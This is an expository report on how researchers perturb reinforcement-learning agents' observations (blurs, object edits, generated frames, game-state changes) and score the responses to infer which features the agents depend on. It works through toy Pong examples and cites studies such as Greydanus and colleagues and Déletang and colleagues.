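# What an agent's responses to altered observations reveal about what it attends to

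## What a response summary is

An observation-response summary is a statistic that describes how a trained artificial agent reacts when an experimenter alters what it observes. The agent may play a video game, navigate a maze or carry out tasks on the web. The experimenter blurs part of the screen, moves an object or changes a line of text, then compares the agent's output before and after. The experimenter condenses many such comparisons into a picture or a number. The aim is to learn which parts of the input the agent's decisions depend on, and sometimes to infer what the agent learned in training.

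"Response summary" is a descriptive name; researchers use terms such as perturbation saliency, feature attribution, counterfactual tests or randomised choice experiments, depending on what they alter and how they combine the results. In a classic example, *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) blurred one small patch of a game frame at a time, measured how far each blur shifted the agent's output, and overlaid the results on the frame to make a saliency map. Saulières (2026) found in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that most methods for explaining a single decision by the importance of input features still use saliency maps, although the maps suit only agents whose input is an image.

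Researchers often say that an agent "attends to" the ball or the road ahead. Here, this means that the agent's output causally depends on the ball or the road. The phrase does not refer to attention weights, which are internal quantities in many language models.

### How reward trains an agent

Most of the game-playing agents in this literature are trained with reinforcement learning, which *Part 1* of OpenAI's introductory tutorial describes as learning by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as a game frame, and takes an action. The environment then changes and returns a reward, a number that is high when things go well. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat actions that led to reward.

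An agent's observation may leave out much of the state of the world. An agent in a maze may see only what is straight ahead, and the same view of a door can occur in many places, as Murphy (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning*. An experimenter can therefore alter the observation alone, or alter the world and let the observation change as a result.

What training tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

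G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, γ = 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in fifteen steps and 0.84 if it takes seventeen. Training therefore slightly favours the quicker route.

The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into action probabilities. The network first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each action. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. If the logits are 2.2 for "up" and 0 for "down", the powers are about 9 and 1, so the probability of moving up is about 9/10.

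Many agents also produce a value estimate, a prediction of the total future reward from the present state. The Atari agents of Greydanus and colleagues used a single network with one output unit for each action and one more for the value. The action outputs and the value output can respond to different things. For example, a threat on the far side of the screen may lower the value estimate long before it changes the agent's next move.

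Language-model agents need a different treatment. If the model writes out its reasoning before it acts, that text nearly determines the action, so the probability the model assigns to the action when naming it is close to 1. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, therefore ran the same situation many times and counted how often each action came up.

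The training procedure does not specify which features of the observation the network should use, so the network can learn to use any feature that helps predict the rewarded action.

### From a feature to a claim in five steps

A response summary is the product of a chain of choices.

1. Choose a feature: a patch of pixels, a whole object, the price shown on a web page.
2. Perturb it, which means changing it deliberately while leaving the rest of the observation as it was.
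3. Record the response, whether in the action probabilities, the logits, the value estimate, the choices made or the final score.
4. Condense many responses, over many frames or episodes, into a map, an average or a ranking.
5. Draw an inference about the agent.

The middle of this chain has a well-developed theory. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed that 26 methods for explaining machine-learning models differ in only three respects: how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they analyse, and how they summarise each feature's influence. By recombining these choices, they produced more than 60 further methods. They also traced the idea of explaining models by removing features to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator compares two cases that differ in only one circumstance and attributes any difference in outcome to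 it.

The first and last steps of the chain depend more on judgement. If an experimenter divides the screen into patches, each patch gets a score but the distance between two objects does not, even if that distance drives the agent's behaviour. The last step is an inference, which *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) makes explicit. In its workflow, an analyst first probes the agent freely, then writes down a causal model that contains the competing hypotheses, estimates the model's probabilities from simulated runs, and uses the model to answer questions whose answers can be checked in the simulator.

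An error in an early step affects the final result. If the blur is too weak to hide the ball, the response will be small whether or not the agent uses the ball, and later averaging won't correct this. It would help to know which combinations of choices work best, but few papers compare methods. Saulières counted 238 papers squarely within the field, and 55 of them compared their explanations with those of another method.

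### Two agents that play alike

For example, in a toy version of the video game Pong, an agent moves its paddle up or down to return a ball. It receives two numbers, b and p. The number b is +1 when the ball is above the agent's paddle and −1 when it is below. The number p is +1 when the opponent's paddle is above the agent's and −1 when it is below. In training, the opponent follows the ball perfectly, so b and p are always equal.

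Let the logit for "down" be 0 and the logit for "up" be

w₁b + w₂p

where training has set the two weights. The first agent uses the ball (w₁ = 2.2, w₂ = 0). The second uses the opponent's paddle (w₁ = 0, w₂ = 2.2). To hide a feature, the experimenter sets its number to 0, which favours neither direction. The table shows the probability of moving up when the ball and the opponent's paddle are both high.

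| Observation | Agent that uses the ball | Agent that uses the paddle |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ball hidden | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Opponent's paddle hidden | 0.9 | 0.5 |

A spectator can observe only the top row, which is the same for both agents. The agents differ in the other two rows.

The opponent's paddle is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in training but is not what the task is about. Trained Pong agents do rely on this shortcut. When Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) made the opponent invisible in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, the agents' performance dropped to the level of random play.

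The fourth step of the chain can go wrong even in this small case. Hiding the ball lowers the first agent's probability of moving up by 0.4 when the ball is high, and raises it by 0.4, from 0.1 to 0.5, when the ball is low. If the ball is high half the time, these changes average to zero, and the agent would appear to ignore the ball. The average absolute change is 0.4.

An agent can also rely on both cues. If both weights are 1.1, it again moves up with probability 0.9 in the unaltered game. Hiding either cue lowers this probability to 0.75, and hiding both lowers it to 0.5. Any two weights that add up to 2.2 produce the same behavior in training, so the two agents in the table are the ends of a continuous range.

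### Dependence, representation and pursuit

Reports of such experiments tend to mix up three claims: that the agent's output depends on a feature, that the network represents the feature as a concept, and that the agent pursues it as a goal. The table above supports only the first.

An agent's output depends on a feature if two observations that differ only in that feature produce different action probabilities or value estimates. One such pair is enough to establish dependence. Failing to find one is weaker evidence that the output doesn't depend on the feature, since the experimenter may have tried the wrong change. For example, suppose an agent uses the ball and falls back on the opponent's paddle whenever the ball disappears. Hiding either one alone would leave the action's probability at 0.9, even though the agent can use both.

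Representation concerns what happens inside the network. The paddle-using agent multiplies one number by 2.2, so it would be a stretch to say it has a concept of an opponent. A larger network might well have one, in the sense that its internal activity encodes the opponent's position in a form that other parts of the network can use. We can't infer either possibility from the input and output alone.

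Conversely, an agent may not use all the information that can be read from its internal activity. Arghal and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, as it moved through a text grid towards a goal square. They trained probes, small networks that read information from the model's internal activity, and these recovered the contents of the grid cells with about 70 per cent accuracy. The probes also located the agent and the goal roughly, often to within two squares. The researchers then replaced the activity at a single layer with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal had moved. Doing this at the text positions the probes had read did not change the model's actions. Replacement had an effect only when it covered all layers at once, and only at certain other positions in the text. These patching experiments were preliminary.

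Pursuit is the most ambitious claim. It means that the agent's behaviour aims at some outcome and would adapt to reach it if circumstances changed. The ball-using agent depends on the ball, but its objective, if it has one, might be to win points, to keep the rally going or simply to stay level with a moving object. All three fit the table. The difference matters for safety because these objectives can lead to different behaviour in new situations. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in such a situation.

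One maze in the study by Arghal and colleagues shows that it can be hard to tell whether an agent is pursuing an object that affects its behaviour. The maze contained a key but no door, so the key had no use. The agent reached the goal square in 98.9 per cent of runs, yet it picked up the key in 17 per cent of them, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. The key plainly affects the agent's behaviour, but it is much less clear whether the agent has a goal of getting keys that would carry over to another task. The researchers conjecture that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction to reach the goal did not fully suppress this association.

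Claims of pursuit also face a more basic objection. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that behavioural tests rely on contestable definitions of "goal" and "agent", while tests of a network's internals assume that goals are internal states that a probe can detect. On their view, a goal need not be a property of the agent and may emerge from its interaction with an environment. If that is right, better probes alone will not settle what an agent pursues. The objection does not affect claims of dependence, because they concern only inputs and outputs. This report discusses the evidence for representation and pursuit later, after describing the measurement.

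### Why watching is not enough

In the toy game, a recording of ordinary play, however long, cannot show what each agent depends on. The ball and the opponent's paddle agree in every frame, so the two agents' action probabilities also match in every frame.

Watching for longer helps if the two cues sometimes separate on their own. But those frames may be unusual in other ways, perhaps because they cluster at the start of a rally, so the observer cannot be sure which difference the agent responded to.

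Statisticians write the two questions differently. P(up | ball high) is the probability that the agent moves up in frames where the ball happens to be high. P(up | do(ball high)) is the probability that it moves up when an experimenter places the ball high, wherever the opponent's paddle is. For the paddle-using agent, the first probability is 0.9. If the opponent's paddle is high half the time and low half the time, the second is the average of 0.9 and 0.1, which is 0.5.

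Déletang and colleagues ran this comparison on trained agents. Their maze was T-shaped, with a reward pill at the end of one arm and a floor of grass or sand. They trained agent A in mazes where the floor type always matched the pill's side, and agent B in mazes with every combination of floor type and side. They then tested both agents in mazes where the floor type matched the pill's side. Agent A went to the pill with probability 0.996 when the pill was on the left and 0.987 when it was on the right. Agent B did so with probability 0.996 on either side. From these results alone, both agents seem to have learned to find pills.

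The researchers then switched the pill's side at random, independently of the floor. Agent B still reached the pill with probability 0.996, but agent A's figures fell to 0.536 and 0.473, about chance. Agent A had learned to choose its arm by the floor type. When the researchers set the floor type instead, agent A's choice followed it with probability 0.996 or 0.987, while agent B's did so with probability near one half.

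This test worked because the analysts already suspected that agent A was using the floor as a cue. Moving the pill would have exposed the agent's failure even without that suspicion, but Déletang and colleagues point out that finding the cue an agent uses in place of the intended one can be much harder.

People who watch agents make the same mistake that the conditional probabilities can lead to. Greydanus and colleagues added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of Atari frames. The pixels encoded an expert agent's most probable move for one group of agents and were random for a control group. Both groups learned to imitate the expert and reached or exceeded human baseline scores. The researchers could not tell the groups apart by their play, but saliency maps showed a clear difference in all three games tested.

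They also showed a small sample of 31 students videos of one agent from each group playing Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks out bricks, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy. From the plain videos, 48.4 per cent wrongly chose the agent that relied on the hints and 35.5 per cent chose the control agent. When the videos included saliency maps, 25.8 per cent chose the agent that relied on the hints and 58.1 per cent chose the control agent.

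## How the observation is changed

Blurring small areas of the observation produced the saliency maps that revealed the hint-reading Atari agents. Experimenters also cover patches, erase objects, insert values from other observations, generate new frames or alter the game itself. Each method compares the real observation with a different substitute, so results for the same agent can differ.

### Editing pixels

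The smallest change is an infinitesimal one. The experimenter calculates how steeply the output would rise or fall if each pixel became slightly brighter. Researchers call the resulting set of slopes the Jacobian. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, write it for Q(s, a), the network's estimate of the return if the agent takes action a in state s. Close to a given frame s₀,

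Q(s, a) ≈ wᵀs + c, where w = ∂Q(s, a)/∂s at s₀

A large entry in w marks a pixel where a slight change would move the estimate a lot. Calculating the slopes takes little compute, whereas perturbation methods need many passes through the network for each input, as *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes.

A slope describes only the effect of very small changes to the frame. In the toy Pong game, the agent that uses the ball moves up with probability 0.9 when b = 1. The slope of that probability is 2.2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.2. By that slope, hiding the ball (b = 0) would lower the probability by about 0.2, but it actually lowers it by 0.4. Greydanus and colleagues made a different objection, that following the slopes tends to lead away from realistic images, towards pixel changes with no physical meaning.

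A cruder method is to slide a patch of one colour across the frame. The patch removes whatever lies beneath it, but it also adds a square with sharp edges. Greydanus and colleagues point out that a grey square might raise an image classifier's confidence that a picture contains an elephant. In Pong, a pale square could resemble a ball, and the agent's response would then combine the effects of losing one object and gaining another. According to Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, black is close to the background colour in most Atari games, so a black patch roughly deletes what it covers.

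Greydanus and colleagues chose a blur in order to remove information while adding as little as possible. For a blur around the pixel (i, j), the altered frame is

Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A(I) ⊙ M

Here I is the current frame, and A(I) is the same frame after a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. M is a mask of weights between 0 and 1, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The mask is a Gaussian bump centered at (i, j) with a variance of 25, so the blur fades out without leaving an edge.

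If a ball pixel has brightness 1, its value in the blurred copy is 0.1, and the mask there is 0.8, its new brightness is 1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.28. A black background pixel beside it, with the same blurred value and mask, rises from 0 to 0.08. The contrast between the two falls from 1 to 0.2, and the ball becomes a smudge. Greydanus and colleagues interpret this as making the agent less certain where the ball is.

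Blurring a uniform region leaves the frame unchanged, because A(I) equals I there, so the method cannot show whether an agent relies on a space being empty. The method also blurs only the latest frame, while the agents in this study had a memory of earlier ones. An agent may therefore respond weakly to a blurred ball because it remembers where the ball was.

The researchers perturbed the memory separately by shrinking its stored values by 1 per cent. In Pong and Breakout, this had the largest effect just before the ball reached the paddle. They cautioned that the agent might be most sensitive at that moment to any perturbation.

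### Editing objects and values

Iyer and colleagues removed whole objects. Their program finds each object by sliding a small reference picture across the screen until it matches, then paints over the object in the background colour. This tests how the agent would value its action if the object were absent. Painting out a ghost in Ms Pac-Man may leave what looks like an ordinary scene with one ghost fewer, but painting out the player's own character produces a scene that does not occur in normal play.

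Removing an object tests whether it matters, but not which of its properties matter. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) changed objects in a strategy game one property at a time, turning a friend into an enemy, a big object into a small one, or a city into a fort, or changing an object's health by 30 per cent. The agent received the game as a stack of layers, so turning a friend into an enemy only required moving its pixels from one layer to another.

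Another option is to fill the gap with values from real data. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compares ways of removing words from the input of text classifiers. One is to average the model's output over possible replacements for the missing word, instead of deleting the word or inserting a blank marker.

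The choice of replacement values can change the result. Suppose the ball and the opponent's paddle are both high in the toy Pong game, and the experimenter replaces the ball's value with one from a random training frame. Half the replacements put the ball low, and the ball-using agent's average probability of moving up falls from 0.9 to 0.5. Now suppose the experimenter draws only from frames in which the opponent's paddle is also high. Every replacement puts the ball high, because the ball and paddle were always high or low together in training. The average stays at 0.9, and the agent appears to ignore the ball. Drawing replacements this way avoids unfamiliar frames, but it therefore cannot separate cues that always occur together.

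### Generating new frames

A generative model can redraw the whole frame. Researchers usually choose an action first, and the model then produces a similar frame in which the agent should take it. For example, if Pac-Man avoids the shortest path to a pill but takes it in a generated frame without the ghost, this suggests that the ghost was the reason he avoided it.

In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) treated changing an observation as image translation, like turning a horse into a zebra while keeping the background. They let a trained agent play, sorted the frames by the action it chose, and trained a generator to convert frames from one group to another. A second network, the discriminator, learned to tell real frames from generated ones and to predict the agent's action. The generator had to produce frames that the discriminator classified as real and assigned to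 the target action. It also had to recover the original frame when translating back, which discouraged needless changes.

The discriminator only approximates the agent, so the researchers also tested the generated frames on the agent itself. Across three Ms Pac-Man agents and two Space Invaders agents, the frames produced the intended action in 46 to 70 per cent of cases, compared with 17 to 28 per cent for the one earlier method. A generated frame is therefore evidence about an agent only after someone has checked how the agent responds to it.

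Even then, the test differs from normal play, in which the agents usually receive four consecutive frames and can detect movement from them. The generator produced a single frame, which the researchers copied four times, so nothing in the scene moved.

In a user study, the generated frames helped participants name the object that mattered most to each of three Ms Pac-Man agents. Participants averaged 1.65 correct answers with the frames and 0.8 without them. The frames did not help them choose which agent to use for a given goal, and some participants complained of visual artefacts.

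*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) uses a model that predicts backwards, from the present state to an earlier one in which the agent would have chosen the action the user expected. In its user study, these earlier states helped people identify what in the environment had caused a failure. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have applied such counterfactual explanations of reinforcement-learning agents only in simple environments such as gridworlds and Atari games.

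### Changing the game itself

The experimenter can also change the game's internal state and let the game draw the frame as usual. For *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Witty, Lee and colleagues built an editable copy of Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The player earns reward by covering line segments for the first time. In this copy, an experimenter can add or remove enemies, move them along their paths, or mark any of the 88 segments as already covered. HackAtari, a later tool, makes comparable changes by editing the game's memory.

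This method keeps the picture consistent with the rules for drawing it. The agent can also continue playing from the altered state, so the experimenter can measure the final score as well as the next action. However, the method requires a simulator that the experimenter can edit, and one is rarely available for the real world or for another company's product.

### Frames the agent never meets

Training shapes a network's output on the observations that occur in training. On other observations, the output may depend on the network's random initial weights.

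The toy Pong game can show this with one extra term. Let the logit for "up" be

w₁b + w₂p + w₃(1 − b²)

In training, b is always +1 or −1, so 1 − b² is always 0. The weight w₃ therefore has no effect on the agent's play, and training leaves it at its random starting value. Suppose that value is −2.2 in the agent that uses only the opponent's paddle (w₁ = 0, w₂ = 2.2). When both cues are high, this agent moves up with probability 0.9. If the experimenter hides the ball by setting b to 0, the logit becomes 2.2 − 2.2 = 0 and the probability falls to 0.5, exactly as it does for the agent that uses the ball.

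The output does depend on b, but the dependence has no part in ordinary play.

Hase and colleagues make the same point with a classifier that learns whether single words are positive or negative. To explain how it classifies a word, the experimenter replaces the word with a blank marker that never appeared in training and compares the two outputs. The replacement did cause the change in output, so the measurement is correct. But people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, and this one also depends on the random seed and the designer's settings, which help determine the output for the marker.

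Their remedy was to include inputs with most of the words removed during training, so that they would no longer be unfamiliar. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets. The same remedy could work for a game-playing agent, but it produces a new agent, which may not use the same cues as the one the experimenter set out to study.

A frame that the game draws normally can still show a state the agent could never reach. Witty and colleagues distinguish states that an agent meets when it follows its own policy, states that it could reach by acting differently, and valid states that no sequence of play can reach. In one example, they created an unreachable state by marking a single segment as covered before play began. The agent's reward fell by an order of magnitude, even though the change left it slightly closer to finishing the level. After changes of this kind, the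 agents mostly stood still and consistently overestimated the value of their position. Starting each training episode with 50 random actions nearly doubled the reward in the unreachable states, which suggests that much of the failure came from narrow experience. Such results are better evidence of how well an agent generalises than of what it uses in a normal game.

Huber, Limmer and André measured how much the type of perturbation affects saliency maps. They covered a frame completely, then uncovered it 84 pixels at a time, starting with the pixels the map ranked highest. If the map is accurate, the agent's output should recover quickly. For the value estimates of their Ms Pac-Man agent, maps made with black patches scored 3.08 when the cover was black, compared with 0.53 for random maps. When the cover was random noise, the same maps scored 0.54, below the 0.85 for random maps.

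Grey patches reversed the pattern, scoring 2.98 under noise and close to the random level under black. Scores varied widely between frames, with standard deviations of about 3 for the best maps. Blurring also did best under noise and poorly under black. A map made with one kind of perturbation may therefore be a poor guide to how the agent responds to another.

### Three classes of intervention

A realistic frame can still make a poor test if the experimenter has changed more than intended. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) sorts interventions by whether they change the game state and whether they change the concepts under study, such as "ball" or "distance to an enemy".

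| Class | Game state | Concepts under study | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Unchanged | Unchanged | Adding adversarial noise to the pixels |
| Semantics-preserving | Changed | Unchanged | Reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | Changed | Changed unintentionally | Moving the player's character to a new position |

Most saliency methods distort the observation. A blur in Breakout changes the picture but not the ball's position in the game. Atrey and colleagues object that the game could not have produced such a picture, so the network's response to it may not be well defined.

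A semantics-preserving intervention, which changes the observation but keeps its meaning for the task, allows a more precise prediction. If an agent has learned to aim at gaps in the brick wall, it should also respond to the gap when the wall is mirrored. If the response disappears, the gap's position probably mattered as well.

The term "fat-hand" comes from causal modelling, where it describes a manipulation that also disturbs other relevant parts of the system. In the toy Pong game, b and p both describe positions relative to the agent's own paddle. To test whether the ball matters, an experimenter might move that paddle from below the ball to above it. This changes b from +1 to −1, but if the opponent's paddle is level with the ball, p changes too. Both agents then reverse their choice, so the experimenter cannot tell them apart.

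An intervention's class depends on the experimenter's question. Moving the player's character changes its distance to every enemy, so it is a fat-hand intervention if the experimenter wants to isolate the effect of one enemy, but it can be the right intervention for a question about the character's position.

### When observation leaves the cause open

One of the six cases in the report by Déletang and colleagues at DeepMind relies on this kind of change. A floor tile at the start of a T-shaped maze indicates which arm holds the reward, with grass for left and sand for right. The agent sees only one tile around itself, so the cue is out of sight by the time it has to turn. Yet an agent without internal memory chose the correct arm in at least 97 per cent of ordinary runs, as did an agent with memory.

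Both agents seem to remember the cue, but the analysts suspected that an agent could instead store the information in its position by following the wall on the correct side to the end. Both agents kept to the correct side in ordinary runs, so the analysts let each one see the cue and walk most of the way up the corridor, then pushed the agent to the opposite wall.

The agent with memory still reached the correct arm with probability 0.996. The agent without memory had been relying on the wall to keep track of the cue, and its probability fell to 0.107 when the cue was grass and 0.004 when it was sand.

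In another case, a red agent and a blue agent stand in a corridor and step left or right at the same moment. One picks its direction at random and the other usually copies it. The analysts wanted to know which was the leader. Because the agents step simultaneously and the pattern of matching steps is the same whichever one leads, the probability that blue was the leader stayed at 0.5 however they moved.

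The analysts then forced the red agent to step left. If blue stepped right, the probability that blue was the leader rose to 0.823, because an imitator would probably have followed. If blue stepped left, the probability fell only to 0.361, because a leader choosing at random would also go left half the time. One forced step may therefore leave much doubt about which agent leads. If blue followed five independent forced steps in a row, the probability that it was the leader would fall to about 5 per cent.

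### Choosing a perturbation

The right perturbation depends on the contrast the question implies. "Does the agent use the ball?" might be about whether the ball is present, which can be tested by erasing it, or about where the ball is, which can be tested by moving it.

Patches or blurs are reasonable for a first look at an unfamiliar agent because they need neither a list of objects nor an editable game. Given the results of Huber, Limmer and André, trying more than one kind of alteration is worthwhile. A region that stands out under black patches but not under a blur may have scored highly because of the patch itself.

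To study an object's role in ordinary play, it is better to edit the game state and stay close to situations that can arise in play. Witty and colleagues found such situations by forcing an agent to take 10 or 20 random actions, or by starting it from positions that people or other agents had reached. These starting points are useful for testing robustness, but they differ from normal play in many ways at once. To isolate a cause, the experimenter should change one thing from a fixed starting point.

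Separating a shortcut from the intended cue requires a combination of cues that training never contained. In the toy Pong game, the experimenter can put the ball high and the opponent's paddle low. The ball-using agent then moves up with probability 0.9 and the paddle-using agent with probability 0.1. This gap of 0.8 is twice the gap from hiding either cue. Each number also has a value that the agent saw in training, so 1 − b² remains 0 and the stray weight w₃ has no effect.

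A stray weight on 1 − bp could still affect the agent's response, because that quantity is 0 when the cues agree and 2 when they disagree. One check is to train several agents from different random seeds and repeat the test on each. A response that recurs in all of them is unlikely to be an accident of the starting weights. If the responses differ, the explanation is less clear, because separate training runs can also lead agents to rely on different cues.

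## How the change in response is scored

In the toy Pong game, a single probability was enough to compare the agent's output before and after a perturbation. Most agents choose among more actions, and many also estimate value, so the experimenter has to decide which outputs to compare and how to turn the difference into one number.

Greydanus and colleagues compared logits. For a blur centred on pixel (i, j) of the frame at time t, their score is

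S(t, i, j) = ½‖u − u′‖²

Here u is the list of logits the agent produces from the original frames, and u′ is the list it produces when the latest frame contains the blur. The quantity ‖u − u′‖² is the sum of the squared changes in the logits.

The frames measure 80 by 80 pixels, so scoring every pixel would take 6,400 extra passes through the network. Greydanus and colleagues instead placed a blur at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 extra passes, and enlarged the resulting 16 by 16 grid of scores to the size of the original frame. Even at this spacing, mapping every frame of a 2,000-frame episode takes 512,000 extra passes.

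### Large scores and unchanged behaviour

Suppose an agent has three actions with logits (2, 1, 0), so their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Blurring one region raises every logit by 1, to (3, 2, 1). The score is ½(1 + 1 + 1) = 1.5, but the probabilities stay the same because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Blurring another region changes the logits to (1, 2, 0). The score is only ½(1 + 1) = 1, although the agent now prefers a different action. A saliency map would show the first region as brighter, even though blurring it has no effect on behaviour.

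Two common alternatives compare the probabilities themselves. If P(a) is the probability of action a before the change and P′(a) its probability afterwards, then

KL divergence = Σ P(a) ln[P(a)/P′(a)]

total variation = ½ Σ |P(a) − P′(a)|

Total variation is the share of probability that moves from some actions to others, so it never exceeds 1. KL divergence has no upper limit, and it grows very large when a likely action becomes almost impossible. The table gives these scores for the two examples and for a third change, which affects only the least likely action.

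| Logits after the change | Half squared logit change | KL divergence | Total variation | Preferred action flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 1) | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | No |
| (1, 2, 0) | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.42 | Yes |
| (2, 1, −3) | 4.5 | 0.18 | 0.09 | No |

In the third row, the probability that the agent takes one of the actions falls from 9 per cent to less than 1 per cent. This change barely affects play, but it has the highest logit score. Subtracting the average change from each logit before squaring would correct the first row's score to 0, but the third row would still score 3, compared with 1 for the second.

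Logits have an advantage over probabilities when the agent is almost certain. If two logits go from (10, 0) to (5, 0), the gap between them halves, but the probability of the preferred action only falls from 0.99995 to 0.993, so a score based on probabilities would barely change. This may partly explain why Greydanus and colleagues found that logits gave sharper maps than probabilities.

The simplest score records whether the preferred action flips. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) applied it to neural networks that plan vehicle routes and found that perturbing the highest-ranked location flipped the decision in about 47 to 52 per cent of steps. A flip is easy to interpret, but whether one occurs depends on how close the decision already was. If two actions have logits of 0.1 and 0, swapping the logits flips the choice but moves only 5 per cent of the probability. The preferred action's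 probability can fall much further, from 0.99 to 0.55, without a flip. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) makes the same point about language models, where flips show that the output crossed a boundary but don't measure the size of the change.

### Scoring actions and scoring value

Greydanus and colleagues used the matching formula, ½(V − V′)², for the value estimate V. Computing this score takes no further passes, because their network produces the logits and the value estimate together.

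Squaring removes the sign, so blurring a bright region on a value map could have either raised or lowered the estimate. The score also depends on the scale of the rewards. A fall from 10 to 8 scores 2, while a fall from 1 to 0.8 scores 0.02, although both are 20 per cent. Comparisons of brightness between games, or between an agent's value map and its action map, are therefore unreliable.

Some agents have no separate value output. A deep Q-network, or DQN, estimates the return for each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. For such agents, Iyer and colleagues scored an object by the change in the chosen action's value when they removed it:

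Q(s, â) − Q(s′, â)

where â is the action the agent chose in the original state s, and s′ is the altered state. If the three numbers in the earlier example were action values, a rise from (2, 1, 0) to (3, 2, 1) would no longer be meaningless. It would mean that the agent expects one more unit of reward whatever it does. But it would still have no bearing on why the agent chose the first action.

The patch comparisons in the previous section come from Huber and colleagues' benchmark of saliency maps for Atari agents. Huber and colleagues separate the two questions by also calculating the advantage, which is the chosen action's value minus the average value of all actions. In the example, the first action's advantage is 1 before and after the uniform rise. If the values instead become (1, 2, 0), its advantage falls from 1 to 0.

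### SARFA

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) introduces SARFA ("specific and relevant feature attribution"), a score designed to explain one chosen action. It illustrates the score with a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen.

White's queen has no part in the trap, but removing it lowers the value of nearly every move, so it scores highly both on the squared change used by Greydanus and colleagues and on the change in the chosen action's value. One of Black's pawns also scores highly on the squared change, but for a different reason. Removing it makes another bishop move more attractive without affecting the move that Stockfish played, and the squared change adds up the effects on all moves.

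SARFA has one term for each problem. The specificity term first converts the action values into relative values with the softmax function:

P(s, a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b), summing over all actions b

It then measures how far the chosen action's share falls:

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

If every action loses the same amount of value, Δp is 0. This is what lowers the queen's score.

The relevance term leaves out the chosen action and applies the softmax function to the remaining ones, before and after the perturbation. If D is the KL divergence between these two sets of shares, then

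K = 1/(1 + D)

K is 1 when the other actions keep their shares relative to one another, and it approaches 0 as those shares change. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two terms, which is low if either term is low:

S = 2KΔp/(K + Δp)

For the change from (2, 1, 0) to (3, 2, 1), Δp is 0 and so is the score. For the change to (1, 2, 0), Δp is 0.42, K is 0.94 and the score is 0.58. SARFA therefore ranks the two examples in the right order.

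The relevance term is less decisive. Suppose that removing a piece leaves the chosen action's value at 2 but raises the third action's value from 0 to 4. The chosen action's share falls by 0.55, K is 0.48, and the score is 0.51. Without the discount from K, the score would be 0.71. A piece that affects only an alternative move can therefore score almost as highly as one that lowers the value of the chosen move. With only two actions, as in the toy Pong game, only one action remains besides the chosen one, so K is always 1 and the term has no effect.

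Whether the pawn should score low is also debatable. Someone who asks why Stockfish made its move instead of the other bishop move would want to know about the pawn, since it made the other move worse. The relevance term suits the narrower question of what makes the chosen move good in itself. SARFA also has no natural way to represent a feature whose removal makes the chosen action more likely, because Δp is then negative and Puri and colleagues define saliency as a number between 0 and 1.

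They tested the maps on forty chess players, who solved fifteen puzzles with or without a saliency map.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Squared change (Greydanus and colleagues) | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Change in chosen action's value (Iyer and colleagues) | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

In the figures Puri and colleagues report, players were much less accurate and slower to answer with maps based on the chosen action's value than with no map, although the researchers write that these maps were marginally better. Players did worse with either of the older scores than with no map.

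In a second test, three strong players marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and SARFA's scores matched their choices better than the older scores did. Huber and colleagues object that such a test measures agreement with human reasoning, which may differ from the agent's.

### What the Atari maps showed

Greydanus and colleagues used their squared scores to study three agents that played better than human baselines. In Pong, the agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. After watching it play, the researchers first thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top.

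The maps suggested instead that the agent attended to little besides its own paddle as the ball approached, with almost no saliency on the ball. After the winning shot, saliency centred on the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had overfitted to this one opponent and was exploiting the game's predictability. The ball and the opponent move deterministically, so a precise series of actions could win the point almost every time.

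The Space Invaders agent appeared to aim at particular aliens. The action map first highlighted an alien, and the value map highlighted the same alien later, when the agent was about to hit it and collect the reward. Both maps also tended to highlight the area above the agent's ship, which may indicate whether the ship has cover or a clear shot.

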